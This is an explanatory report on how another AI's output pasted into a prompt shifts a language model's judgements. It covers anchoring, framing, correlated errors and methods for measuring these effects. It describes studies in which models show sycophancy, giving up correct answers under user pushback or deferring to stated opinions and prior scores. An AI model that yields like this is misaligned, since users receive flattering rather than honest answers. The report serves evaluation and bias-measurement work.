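# How AI-generated content in a prompt biases a language model's later judgements

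## What it means to ask a model about another system's output

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing probabilities for each token from the prompt and the text it has written so far. The prompt often contains another AI system's output. For example, a student might paste one chatbot's comments on an essay into a second chatbot, or a company's software might send one model's draft to another for checking. The earlier output can change the second model's answer, with or without good reason.

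In this report, the *source model* is the AI system whose output goes into the prompt, and the *pasted text* is that output as it appears there. The *judging model* reads the prompt and gives an answer, a score or an opinion. Its *baseline judgement* is the one it gives on the same item without the pasted text.

Suppose Nadia wants to repair bicycles from a van, and she asks a chatbot to assess her business plan. It rates the plan 7 out of 10, praises the lack of competitors nearby and projects that the van will break even in fourteen months, but it misses that the budget has no line for insurance. Nadia pastes this assessment into another company's chatbot and asks for its opinion.

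### Why the pasted text acts on the answer

The probability of a whole text, as Anagnostidis and Bulian set it out in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (2024), is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. The first chatbot's assessment is in the prompt, so it is part of $w_{<t}$ for every token of the second chatbot's reply. Nadia may have included it only to show the layout she likes, but the formula has no term for her reasons. Training teaches models to treat a quoted document differently from an instruction, and asking the model to ignore the assessment may help. But that request only adds text to the prompt, which still contains the "7 out of 10".

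The size of the effect has to be measured, because a passage can enter the calculation and barely change the probabilities. If $x$ is Nadia's question together with her plan, $e$ is the pasted assessment and $y$ is a verdict such as "go ahead", then the baseline judgement comes from $P(y\mid x)$ and the judgement after pasting comes from $P(y\mid x,e)$. The basic experiment compares the two.

More text counts as $e$ than users may realise. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". This includes the developer's standing instructions, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the earlier turns of the conversation. If Nadia discussed the assessment twenty messages ago, that discussion is probably still in the context window, unless the software has trimmed or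 summarised the history. Only a *fresh context*, a new session with none of the earlier conversation, reliably starts without it.

### Judging the text and judging the matter

Nadia could ask the second chatbot "Is this a good assessment?" or "Is my plan sound?" People confuse these questions, and a vague "What do you think?" leaves the model to pick one. The answers can be opposite, since a careless assessment may still reach the right verdict on a sound plan, and one that looks careful may recommend a van business that will go bankrupt.

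When Nadia asks about the assessment, the second chatbot is judging the pasted text, so the text has to affect the answer. There is strictly no baseline judgement, because without the text there is nothing to judge. Bias here means that the verdict changes with something other than the text's quality, such as Nadia's remark that she liked it or a score from an earlier judge. When she asks about the plan, the assessment is only testimony about it. The second chatbot could have judged the plan without the assessment, so she can directly compare its verdicts with and without it.

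A model still needs the relevant source material to judge a text well. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a collection of AI answers in which people had marked the errors. A user wanted to know what people typically pay to build a second storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them. A judging model that saw only this reply found no errors in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave the cost as 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

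Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a larger benchmark, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. If Nadia pastes the assessment but not the plan, the second chatbot may well praise the assessment for being fluent and balanced, because it can't see that the plan's budget leaves out insurance.

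### Where this happens

Nadia's method of copying an answer from one chatbot to another by hand may not be very common. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Comparing the responses of several chatbots was among the least common ways they checked an answer, well behind looking things up online.

Some products have since built the comparison in. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature named Critique to Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes research reports. By default, when the choice of model is left on automatic, Anthropic's Claude reviews drafts from OpenAI's GPT, as Constellation Research reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). Microsoft credited this arrangement with a 13.8% higher score on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, according to Petri's *Microsoft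 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*. Review by a second model can therefore improve the final report, but the improvement doesn't show how independent the reviewer was. Microsoft says a companion feature, Model Council, runs the same question through GPT and Claude at the same time and keeps both full reports. Nadia's pasting resembles Critique. To imitate Model Council, she would give the second chatbot only the plan.

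Much of the research concerns models that grade other models' outputs, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*. Developers use these judges to produce training data, moderate content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score from one round can stay in the prompt for the next, as a tag on the revised draft or a label from an earlier stage. The system's designers may wrongly assume that each round is an independent judgement.

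AI-generated text can also enter a prompt without anyone pasting it in. Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering (*retrieval-augmented generation*), and some of those documents come from language models. Kumar and colleagues cite an estimate that, within a year of ChatGPT's release, 17.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts showed signs of language-model use. In a chain of agents, one program plans, another searches and a third writes. Each passes its plans, drafts and tool results to the next, often without any person reading them.

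### How the pasted text can move the answer

*Anchoring* is the movement of a judgement towards a value or verdict seen beforehand. The second chatbot might have given Nadia 5 out of 10 if it had seen only the plan, but it gives 6.5 after seeing the first chatbot's 7. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65.

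Unlike a spin of the wheel, a chatbot's 7 may carry information about the plan. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a way to separate the influence of a bare number from that of its apparent authority. The experimenters took questions with known numerical answers and made anchors by multiplying or dividing the true value by 1.5. Some prompts presented these anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, while others presented the same anchors as figures from a "reliable reference source". Following the random number is hard to defend, but following the reference is more reasonable, at least for a model that doesn't know the answer.

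*Framing* is a choice of wording or emphasis that leaves the stated facts unchanged. "Breaks even after only fourteen months" and "loses money for more than a year" can describe the same forecast for the van. Framing strongly affects people's choices. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants overwhelmingly preferred a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives to an identical one described as leaving 400 people dead.

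*Fact selection* is the source model's choice of which facts to include or leave out. The missing insurance is an example. Fact selection is more serious than framing because a careful reader can correct for slanted wording but can't recover a fact missing from the prompt. Even when Nadia also pastes the plan, an assessment that focuses on competitors and timing may shift the second reply towards those topics and away from the budget.

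Source models may also lean in a consistent direction. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models steer advice towards their own opinions without saying so. The researchers first made each model choose a side on a question. Judges who did not know which model had written the advice then scored how far it backed either side, from −4 to +4. Such a lean could reach Nadia's second chatbot through the wording, the choice of facts, or both.

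*Sycophancy* is when a model shifts towards the view it infers its user holds, further than the evidence warrants. Nadia would see it if the second chatbot's verdict on the van became more favourable after she said she loved the first assessment. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, also counts flattery and a reluctance to challenge the user.

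Research on sycophancy in language models is only a few years old. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions even before any training on human feedback, and that this training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023).

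One of those tasks comes close to Nadia's situation. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with an added sentence saying that the user liked or disliked the piece. A language model had written the arguments and poems, so the task tested how assistants judge AI output. The comments became more positive or negative to match the user's opinion, though the pieces hadn't changed. In another task, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

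The assistants in that study are long out of date, but the behaviour has persisted. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report, launched by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when researchers pushed back. Yao and colleagues distinguish changing an answer after pushback from deferring to a claim included in the prompt with the question. Nadia's pasted assessment invites deference. If she instead waits for the second chatbot's verdict and then objects that the other one gave a 7, she is testing whether it changes its answer under pushback.

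*Conformity* is movement towards an answer that the prompt credits to other people or models. If Nadia reported that four AI systems had found the plan viable, without giving her own opinion, a model that then shifted towards calling it viable would be conforming. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tests this with a single sentence, "Another participant says the answer is X", which by itself gives no argument and no hint of what the user thinks. Outside the laboratory, conformity is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, because a user who pastes in praise of her own plan appears to agree with that praise.

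An *order effect* is a change in judgement that comes only from where or when material appears. Nadia can put the plan before or after the assessment, or ask the second chatbot to rate the plan before showing it the assessment. In the last case, the chatbot's first rating also stays in the prompt and may affect the next one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, suggests that such effects can differ between models, releases and system prompts, so test results from last year's version may not hold for this year's.

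One pasted paragraph can do several of these things at once. The assessment of the van contains a number, a cheerful tone and an omission, and Nadia's reason for sharing it may be obvious. If the second chatbot's score rises by two points, we can't tell from the rise alone which element caused it. To find out, experimenters use a *matched control*, a prompt identical to the test prompt except that the one element under test is removed or replaced.

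### What depends on an AI having written it

A human consultant's report on the van could anchor the model's judgement, frame the question and omit facts just as an AI's report could, and the order of the documents would matter just as much. Sycophancy can occur whenever the user's opinion is visible, and conformity can occur even when the other voices are human. Even text that looks typical of AI can affect the judgement simply as text, whoever wrote it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a visible chain of reasoning misled judging models in much the same way whether they were checking their own answer or acting as a separate judge.

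Shared errors depend on which model wrote the output. Two models with similar training may both overlook the insurance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Self-preference*, a judging model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges do, also depends on which model wrote the output. *Re-Search* (2026) ran a related test with whole model families and found a gap of 0.17 to 0.33 points.

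The *source label*, the statement in the prompt of who produced the pasted text, can affect a model's judgement even when it is false. If Nadia heads a consultant's report "ChatGPT wrote this", the model may react to the name even though a person wrote the report. Labels that name people can also have effects, so a reaction to "ChatGPT" is specific to AI only if a comparable human name doesn't produce it. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with identical text fell from 95% to 15% when the stated source changed. Shared errors can occur without a label, and they can pass unnoticed down a chain of agents in which nobody has recorded who wrote what.

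## Telling bias from a justified change of mind

Nadia's second chatbot may be right to change its verdict after reading the first chatbot's assessment. Another system's answer is evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often that system is right. Testing for bias therefore means working out how much the evidence justifies changing the verdict, then checking whether the chatbot changed it by more than that.

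Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the justified amount. Suppose the question is whether the van will break even within two years, where A means no and B means yes. From the plan alone, the second chatbot gives B a probability of 0.3. The pasted assessment says B. If the first chatbot answers such questions correctly with probability $a$, whichever answer is true, then the new probability should be

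$$P(B\mid \text{source says }B)=\frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a+0.7\,(1-a)}$$

The numerator is the chance that B is true and the source gives B as its answer. The denominator adds the chance that A is true and the source wrongly gives B. If the first chatbot is right 80% of the time, the probability of B is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and the second chatbot should switch from no to yes. If the first chatbot is right 60% of the time, the probability of B rises only to about 0.39, and the answer should still be no. If someone tossed a coin to choose the pasted answer, $a$ is 0.5 and the probability of B stays at 0.3.

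So switching to yes is correct with the 80% source but an overreaction with the 60% source. Staying at 0.3 would be a mistake with either source.

The same calculation is simpler in odds, which are the probability of B divided by the probability of A. The chatbot starts at odds of 3 to 7. An 80% source multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives 12 to 7. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an 80% source should add about 1.39 to the log-odds, whatever the judging model's starting odds.

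The 80% has to be the source's accuracy on questions like this one. A chatbot that gets 80% on a general-knowledge test may do much worse on small-business budgets. The example also treats the pasted answer as a bare yes. If the answer mentions a repair contract that Nadia forgot to include in her plan, that fact could justify a larger change in judgement than the chatbot's track record does.

Whether the model was justified in changing its mind doesn't depend on whether the van actually breaks even. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support the model had for it at the time. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported claim that turns out to be true.

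### How much a second pasted answer adds

Suppose Nadia also pastes in an assessment from a third chatbot, which also says B and is also right 80% of the time. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the odds of B quadruple again and its probability rises to about 0.87. If they always make the same mistakes, the second answer was predictable from the first, so the probability stays at 0.63.

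Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

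Models from the same company or with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Two sources are likely to share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are tempting to anybody. Their agreement on a tempting option is still weak evidence that it is correct, whether the cause is shared training or a badly written question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

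For Nadia's calculation, the important quantity is how often two sources are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it in terms of the two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between the errors, $\rho$:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two sources that are each right 80% of the time are both wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if their errors are identical. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models that were current in mid-2026. On a mixed set of fairly easy questions, it averaged 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38, respectively.

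With the first pair of figures, two agreeing sources in Nadia's example should raise B to about 0.71 if they come from one developer and to about 0.73 if they come from different developers. Independent sources would have raised it to 0.87. Getting the extra assessment from another company therefore helps her very little.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

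With larger groups the loss grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the judges' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

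The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

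A review has no fixed list of answers, but two reviews can still find the same defects. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 defects in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Of the defects found by at least one of two reviews, 52.2% were found by both when the same model did both reviews, compared with 37–46% when different models did them. If the missing insurance in Nadia's budget is like these defects, a different model is somewhat more likely to notice it than a second run of the first model.

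### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

An experimenter who tells the judging model how accurate a source is can calculate the right response and compare it with the model's actual response. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, and the next prompt gave it another language model's answer and how often that model was right. The researchers invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

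The first model's confidence was calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. When Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B could not see its own first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. Even when the prompt said that the adviser was 50% accurate and that this was chance level, Gemma usually gave up its first answer if its initial confidence was below about 0.77. Under Bayes' rule, that advice should not have changed its confidence at all.

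Newer models also adjust in the right direction when told how accurate a source has been. Shapira and colleagues gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic a wrong answer, along with the share of earlier questions its source had got right. The models followed the answer more often as that share rose. This loosely fits Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the models adjusted by the right amount. Shapira and colleagues use the rule only as a standard for judging updates, and don't assume that models calculate this way.

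Many questions put to a chatbot have no agreed answer. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Their tasks included judging whether an action was moral and predicting how a negotiation would end. They asked each model how likely an outcome $X$ was, how likely a piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true, and how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were false. From these three estimates (marked with hats) they calculated what the model ought to say after learning $E$:

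$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)}{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)+\hat P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-\hat P(X))}$$

The *Bayesian error* is the typical gap between $P^*$ and the probability the model gives. To calculate it, Atwell and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root (the root mean square).

To isolate sycophancy, the researchers asked for the final probability in three versions of the prompt. One gave only the evidence, another added that a named person believed $X$, and the last replaced the name with "I". If a model's probability moves further with "I" than with the name, the extra movement comes from the user holding the view, because the opinion is otherwise the same.

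The split differed greatly between models. For GPT-4o mini, 0.323 of the full 0.398 shift in log-odds already appeared with the named person. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, nearly the whole shift of 1.16 came from the word "I". Someone who tested only the "I" version would have counted both shifts entirely as sycophancy.

If the model had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion generally pushed it further from the calculated value, which increased its Bayesian error. If it had underreacted, the opinion generally pushed it closer to that value, an improvement that Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second, so the overall change was close to zero.

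This standard has two problems. First, a model can be perfectly consistent and still have unreasonable probabilities. Second, Atwell and colleagues start from the idea that an opinion is evidence, but their $P^*$ doesn't include the opinion, so a model that sensibly gives a user's view a little weight can score as less rational. The comparison between "I" and the named person avoids the second problem, which makes it the more useful of their two measures for sycophancy.

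### What a randomly chosen answer can prove

It is hard to measure how pasted answers from a real system affect the judging model, because both tend to be right on easy questions and so will often agree without either affecting the other. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing the pasted answer at random, so that whether it is right doesn't depend on how easy the question is.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) used yes-or-no questions. A prompt might say that nine other language models had all answered no. For each question, that unanimous answer had a 50% chance of being correct, so it gave no information about the right answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise made earlier scores uninformative by drawing them without regard to the quality of the text.

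Because the pasted answers were chosen at random, any consistent relation between them and the model's judgements must come from the pasted text's influence. This influence doesn't prove that the model is irrational, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the answers were random. If there is good reason to expect nine other systems to be right, the model should follow them, just as a driver who follows a road sign that someone has turned round hasn't reasoned badly.

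To show that a change of mind is irrational, the experimenter has to tell the model in the prompt that the source is worthless. Kumaran and colleagues' adviser, which was described as 50% accurate, comes close to this, and so does the random-number generator in the estimation experiment described earlier.

Even a rational update can make a second opinion less independent. Suppose Nadia's second chatbot moves from 0.3 to 0.63, and so from no to yes, because it correctly treats the first as an 80% source. If Nadia counts two votes for the van, she counts the first chatbot's opinion twice and never learns that the second would have said no on its own. She may want the second chatbot to use the first's assessment in a final recommendation that combines all the evidence, but if she wants a second vote, she needs its baseline judgement.

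### The measures

Researchers report the effect of a pasted answer in several ways. In the formulas below, each of the $N$ items is one question or one text to judge. For item $i$, $b_i$ is the baseline answer, $s_i$ is the pasted answer, $y_i$ is the judging model's answer after reading the pasted answer, and $t_i$ is the correct answer. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

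*Influence* is the share of cases in which the judging model gives the pasted answer. Bajaj and Tiganj call it conformity.

$$\text{Influence}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[y_i=s_i]$$

This also counts items on which the model would have given that answer anyway. If a coin toss picks the pasted answer from two options, a model that ignores the text will still match it about half the time. The fair comparison is with the share of items whose baseline answer matches the pasted one ($b_i=s_i$).

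*Harmful conformity* is the same share among items where the pasted answer is wrong:

$$\text{Harmful conformity}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[y_i=s_i \text{ and } s_i\neq t_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i\neq t_i]}$$

Measuring bias also requires a baseline error rate, taken without the AI-generated text. On one set of reading questions, the models Bajaj and Tiganj tested gave the wrong answer 16% of the time when the prompt attributed that answer to nine other language models. They got 10–12% of the questions wrong with no pasted answer, so the text probably accounts for only about five percentage points.

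The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer differs from the baseline:

$$\text{Flip rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[y_i\neq b_i]$$

For scores, where a small movement matters too, the usual measure is the *mean score shift*. If $r_i$ is the average baseline score for an item and $r_i'$ the average score with the pasted text, then

$$\text{Mean score shift}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i'-r_i)$$

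Averaging the shift across all pasted scores can hide anchoring. If half the scores are above the baseline and half are below, a model that moves towards every one of them may have an average shift of zero. The experimenter should calculate the shift separately for high and low pasted scores.

The *log-odds shift* detects movement that isn't large enough to change the answer. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the pasted answer at baseline, and $p_i'$ is that probability after reading it, then

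$$\text{Log-odds shift}_i=\ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}-\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Moving from a probability of 0.3 to 0.63 is a log-odds shift of about 1.39, and so is moving from 0.8 to 0.94, although only the first changes the answer. A source that is right with probability $a$ should produce a shift of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, so a measured shift can be converted into the reliability that would justify it. In Bajaj and Tiganj's test of Llama 3.3 70B, nine language models that contradicted the correct answer produced an average shift of 3.70. By Bayes' rule, that would be appropriate if the group were right about 98% of the time.

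The practical obstacle is getting the probabilities, which Bajaj and Tiganj could do for only one of their four models. An experimenter can instead ask the model to state a percentage, or estimate the probability from repeated answers. But if the repeated answers are all the same, the estimate is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite.

### Corrections and new errors

The flip rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. In an invented example, three judging models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. Each model then reads a pasted answer to every question and changes 20 of its own answers.

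| Invented example | Flip rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 18 | 2 | 86 |
| Model 2 | 20% | 4 | 16 | 58 |
| Model 3 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 70 |

Model 1 has become much better and Model 2 much worse. Model 3's accuracy is unchanged, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it makes ten new errors.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, calculate the two directions separately and provoke them in different ways. For *unsupported yielding*, they take questions the model first answered correctly, suggest a wrong answer without giving a reason, and count how often the model abandons the right one. For *rational updating*, they take questions it first got wrong, supply a note with real evidence, and count how often it corrects itself:

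$$R_{\text{yield}}=\frac{\text{right answers lost under pressure}}{\text{answers right at first}}\qquad R_{\text{update}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected by evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

The denominators matter when comparing lost and corrected answers. Model 2 in the invented table loses 16 of its 70 right answers (23%) and corrects 4 of its 30 wrong ones (13%).

Ma and colleagues then trained small open models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of updating on real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Any remedy for sycophancy can make a model less likely to change its answer even when it should, and a test that includes only wrong suggestions won't detect this.

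The same ambiguity affects comparisons between finished models. Shapira and colleagues found that when the user endorsed an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but when a source described as trustworthy endorsed the answer, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions in this test.

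### Designing the comparison

The measures are reliable only if the prompts they compare are well matched. Nadia can get a matched control for the score by deleting only "7 out of 10" from the assessment. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) delete only the user's objection from a recorded conversation. The effect is the flip rate with the test prompt minus the flip rate with the matched control.

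Replacing the advice with a placeholder sometimes works better than deleting it. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the adviser's answer with "xx" and kept the rest of the prompt, including the statement of the adviser's accuracy. When the model changed its answer in that version, the change came from chance and small differences in the prompt, so the rate of these changes is the rate to expect when the advice contains no information.

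A *paraphrase control* expresses the same content in other words, to test whether wording alone changes the model's answers. If a reworded prompt without the pasted answer flips as many answers as the pasted answer does, the model may just be sensitive to any rewording. The sentence under test also needs several versions, because the result can depend a lot on its phrasing. In a small trial on Llama 3.2 3B, Atwell and colleagues measured a total shift of 0.48 when the opinion began with "think" and 1.11 when it began with "is pretty sure", though the second phrase also expresses more confidence, so it isn't a strict paraphrase.

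Models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. Suppose the second chatbot answers yes to Nadia's question in 30% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will then give different answers 42% of the time ($2\times0.3\times0.7$). If an experimenter runs the prompt once without the assessment and once with it, the answer could therefore change even if the assessment has no effect.

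Selecting items by a single run creates another false effect. If a model is right in 70% of runs on some question and the experimenter keeps only the runs where it was right, repeating the question unchanged will still give a wrong answer 30% of the time. Without a control, these errors look like harm from the pasted text.

Repeated baseline runs solve both problems and also reveal the *near-boundary items*, on which the model's own answers are divided. Setting the model to always pick the most probable token removes most of the variation but hides which items are near the boundary, since an answer with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. The number of runs limits how precisely the baseline can be estimated. Huang and Zhang note that even after 21 identical answers, the true rate of the other answer could be as high as 13%.

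A model should switch answers more easily when it was already nearly undecided. If a source that is right 80% of the time supports answer B, a model that first gave B a probability of 0.45 should raise it to 0.77, which justifies a switch. A switch isn't justified if B started at 0.05, because the same source raises it only to 0.17. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled each model's answers 50 or 100 times before suggesting a wrong alternative. On business questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when all its earlier samples had agreed and 29.9% of the time when they hadn't. On economics questions, the corresponding rates for Llama 3.3 70B were 7.0% and 77.2%.

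Guo and colleagues call switches pure sycophancy when the model had always given the same answer, and attribute the others to uncertainty. This split is useful, but Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can be consistently wrong, and that models from different companies share confident errors more often than chance predicts. A model may therefore have good reason to reconsider an answer it has given 100 times.

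Finally, thousands of responses don't make a large experiment if they all concern a few items. Suppose the effect of the pasted text varies from item to item with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{item}}$, and from one repeated call to the next with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{call}}$. With $m$ calls for each of $N$ items, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{Nm}}$$

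More calls shrink only the second term. If the effect on a score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across 20 items, more calls can't bring the standard error below 0.11.

For this reason, Kapetanovic and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on the 20 texts in their study, although they collected 185,271 valid responses about them. Song ran 900 review sessions but tested the differences on the 30 reviewed pieces. A common method is the *bootstrap*, in which the experimenter repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect each time. The spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on which items were in the test.

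Nadia has only one item to test, her business plan. If she runs it fifty times with the assessment and fifty times without, she'll find out how far the assessment moves the chatbot's verdict on her plan, but not how the chatbot treats business plans in general.

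## Measuring how a pasted answer changes the model's own answer

Most experiments on pasted answers use multiple-choice questions, because each has a known correct answer and a changed answer is easy to count. One such question about Nadia's plan could be "Does the budget leave out fuel, tools, parking or insurance?" The correct answer is insurance.

The experimenter first records the judging model's baseline answer to this question, either as one option or as a probability for each. The experimenter then asks a source model to explain briefly why the answer is fuel, and repeats the request with tools, parking and insurance as the answer. The experimenter pastes each explanation into a separate copy of the question. The judging model answers each copy in a fresh context, and the experimenter compares those answers with the baseline.

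The source model argues for each of the four options, so a model unaffected by the pasted text would give the same answer all four times and match the pasted answer once. Its influence score would be 25%, however good its own answers are. The design also makes three-quarters of the pasted advice wrong, so a real chatbot would probably give much better advice.

### Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon

Anagnostidis and Bulian ran this experiment in 2024 on three open models, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and Falcon 40B. Llama 2 also wrote the explanations. The questions came from eight existing sets, with at most 200 from each. Four sets test common sense, and the others cover facts from Wikipedia, graduate-level science, long articles and short passages. The researchers took the most probable option letter as the model's answer instead of letting the model write freely.

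| Judging model | Influence of a bare answer | Influence of an answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 93.8% | 86.5% |
| Mixtral | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Falcon 40B | 79.7% | 84.5% |

All these figures are far above the no-effect level, which is 50% for questions with two options and 20% for questions with five. On four-option questions, a model with an influence score of 88.5% must be following at least 84% of the wrong advice, even if it follows all the correct advice.

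Some of this deference is reasonable. For three of the question sets, Llama 2 received background material to argue from, such as part of the article a question was about. A judging model without that material has little reason to prefer its own guess.

Influence also rose with model size, from 66.8% when Llama 2 7B both wrote and judged the explanations to 92.7% when Llama 2 70B did both. The main test gives 86.5% for what appears to be the same 70B pairing, so differences of a few points in this paper may not mean much.

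### Whether an explanation adds to the effect

Anagnostidis and Bulian write in their abstract that explanations sway models "irrespective of the quality of the explanation", but their results don't quite fit this. Llama 2 and Mixtral followed an answer less often when it came with an explanation, and the researchers suggest that the explanation gave the models a chance to detect faulty reasoning. Falcon followed an answer more often when it came with an explanation. Mixtral also followed wrong advice less often on the question sets where its baseline accuracy was high.

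An extra test in the paper's appendix is the strongest evidence against the abstract's claim. The researchers took school-level maths problems and added three random numbers between 1 and 1,000 as wrong options. Llama 2 70B followed a wrong answer 98% of the time when it was given alone, but only 16% of the time when it came with an explanation. An explanation for a wrong answer has to contain a false step, which the model could usually detect. This was an easy case, though, because most of the random numbers must have been absurd.

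I would expect quality to matter most when the judging model can check the explanation.

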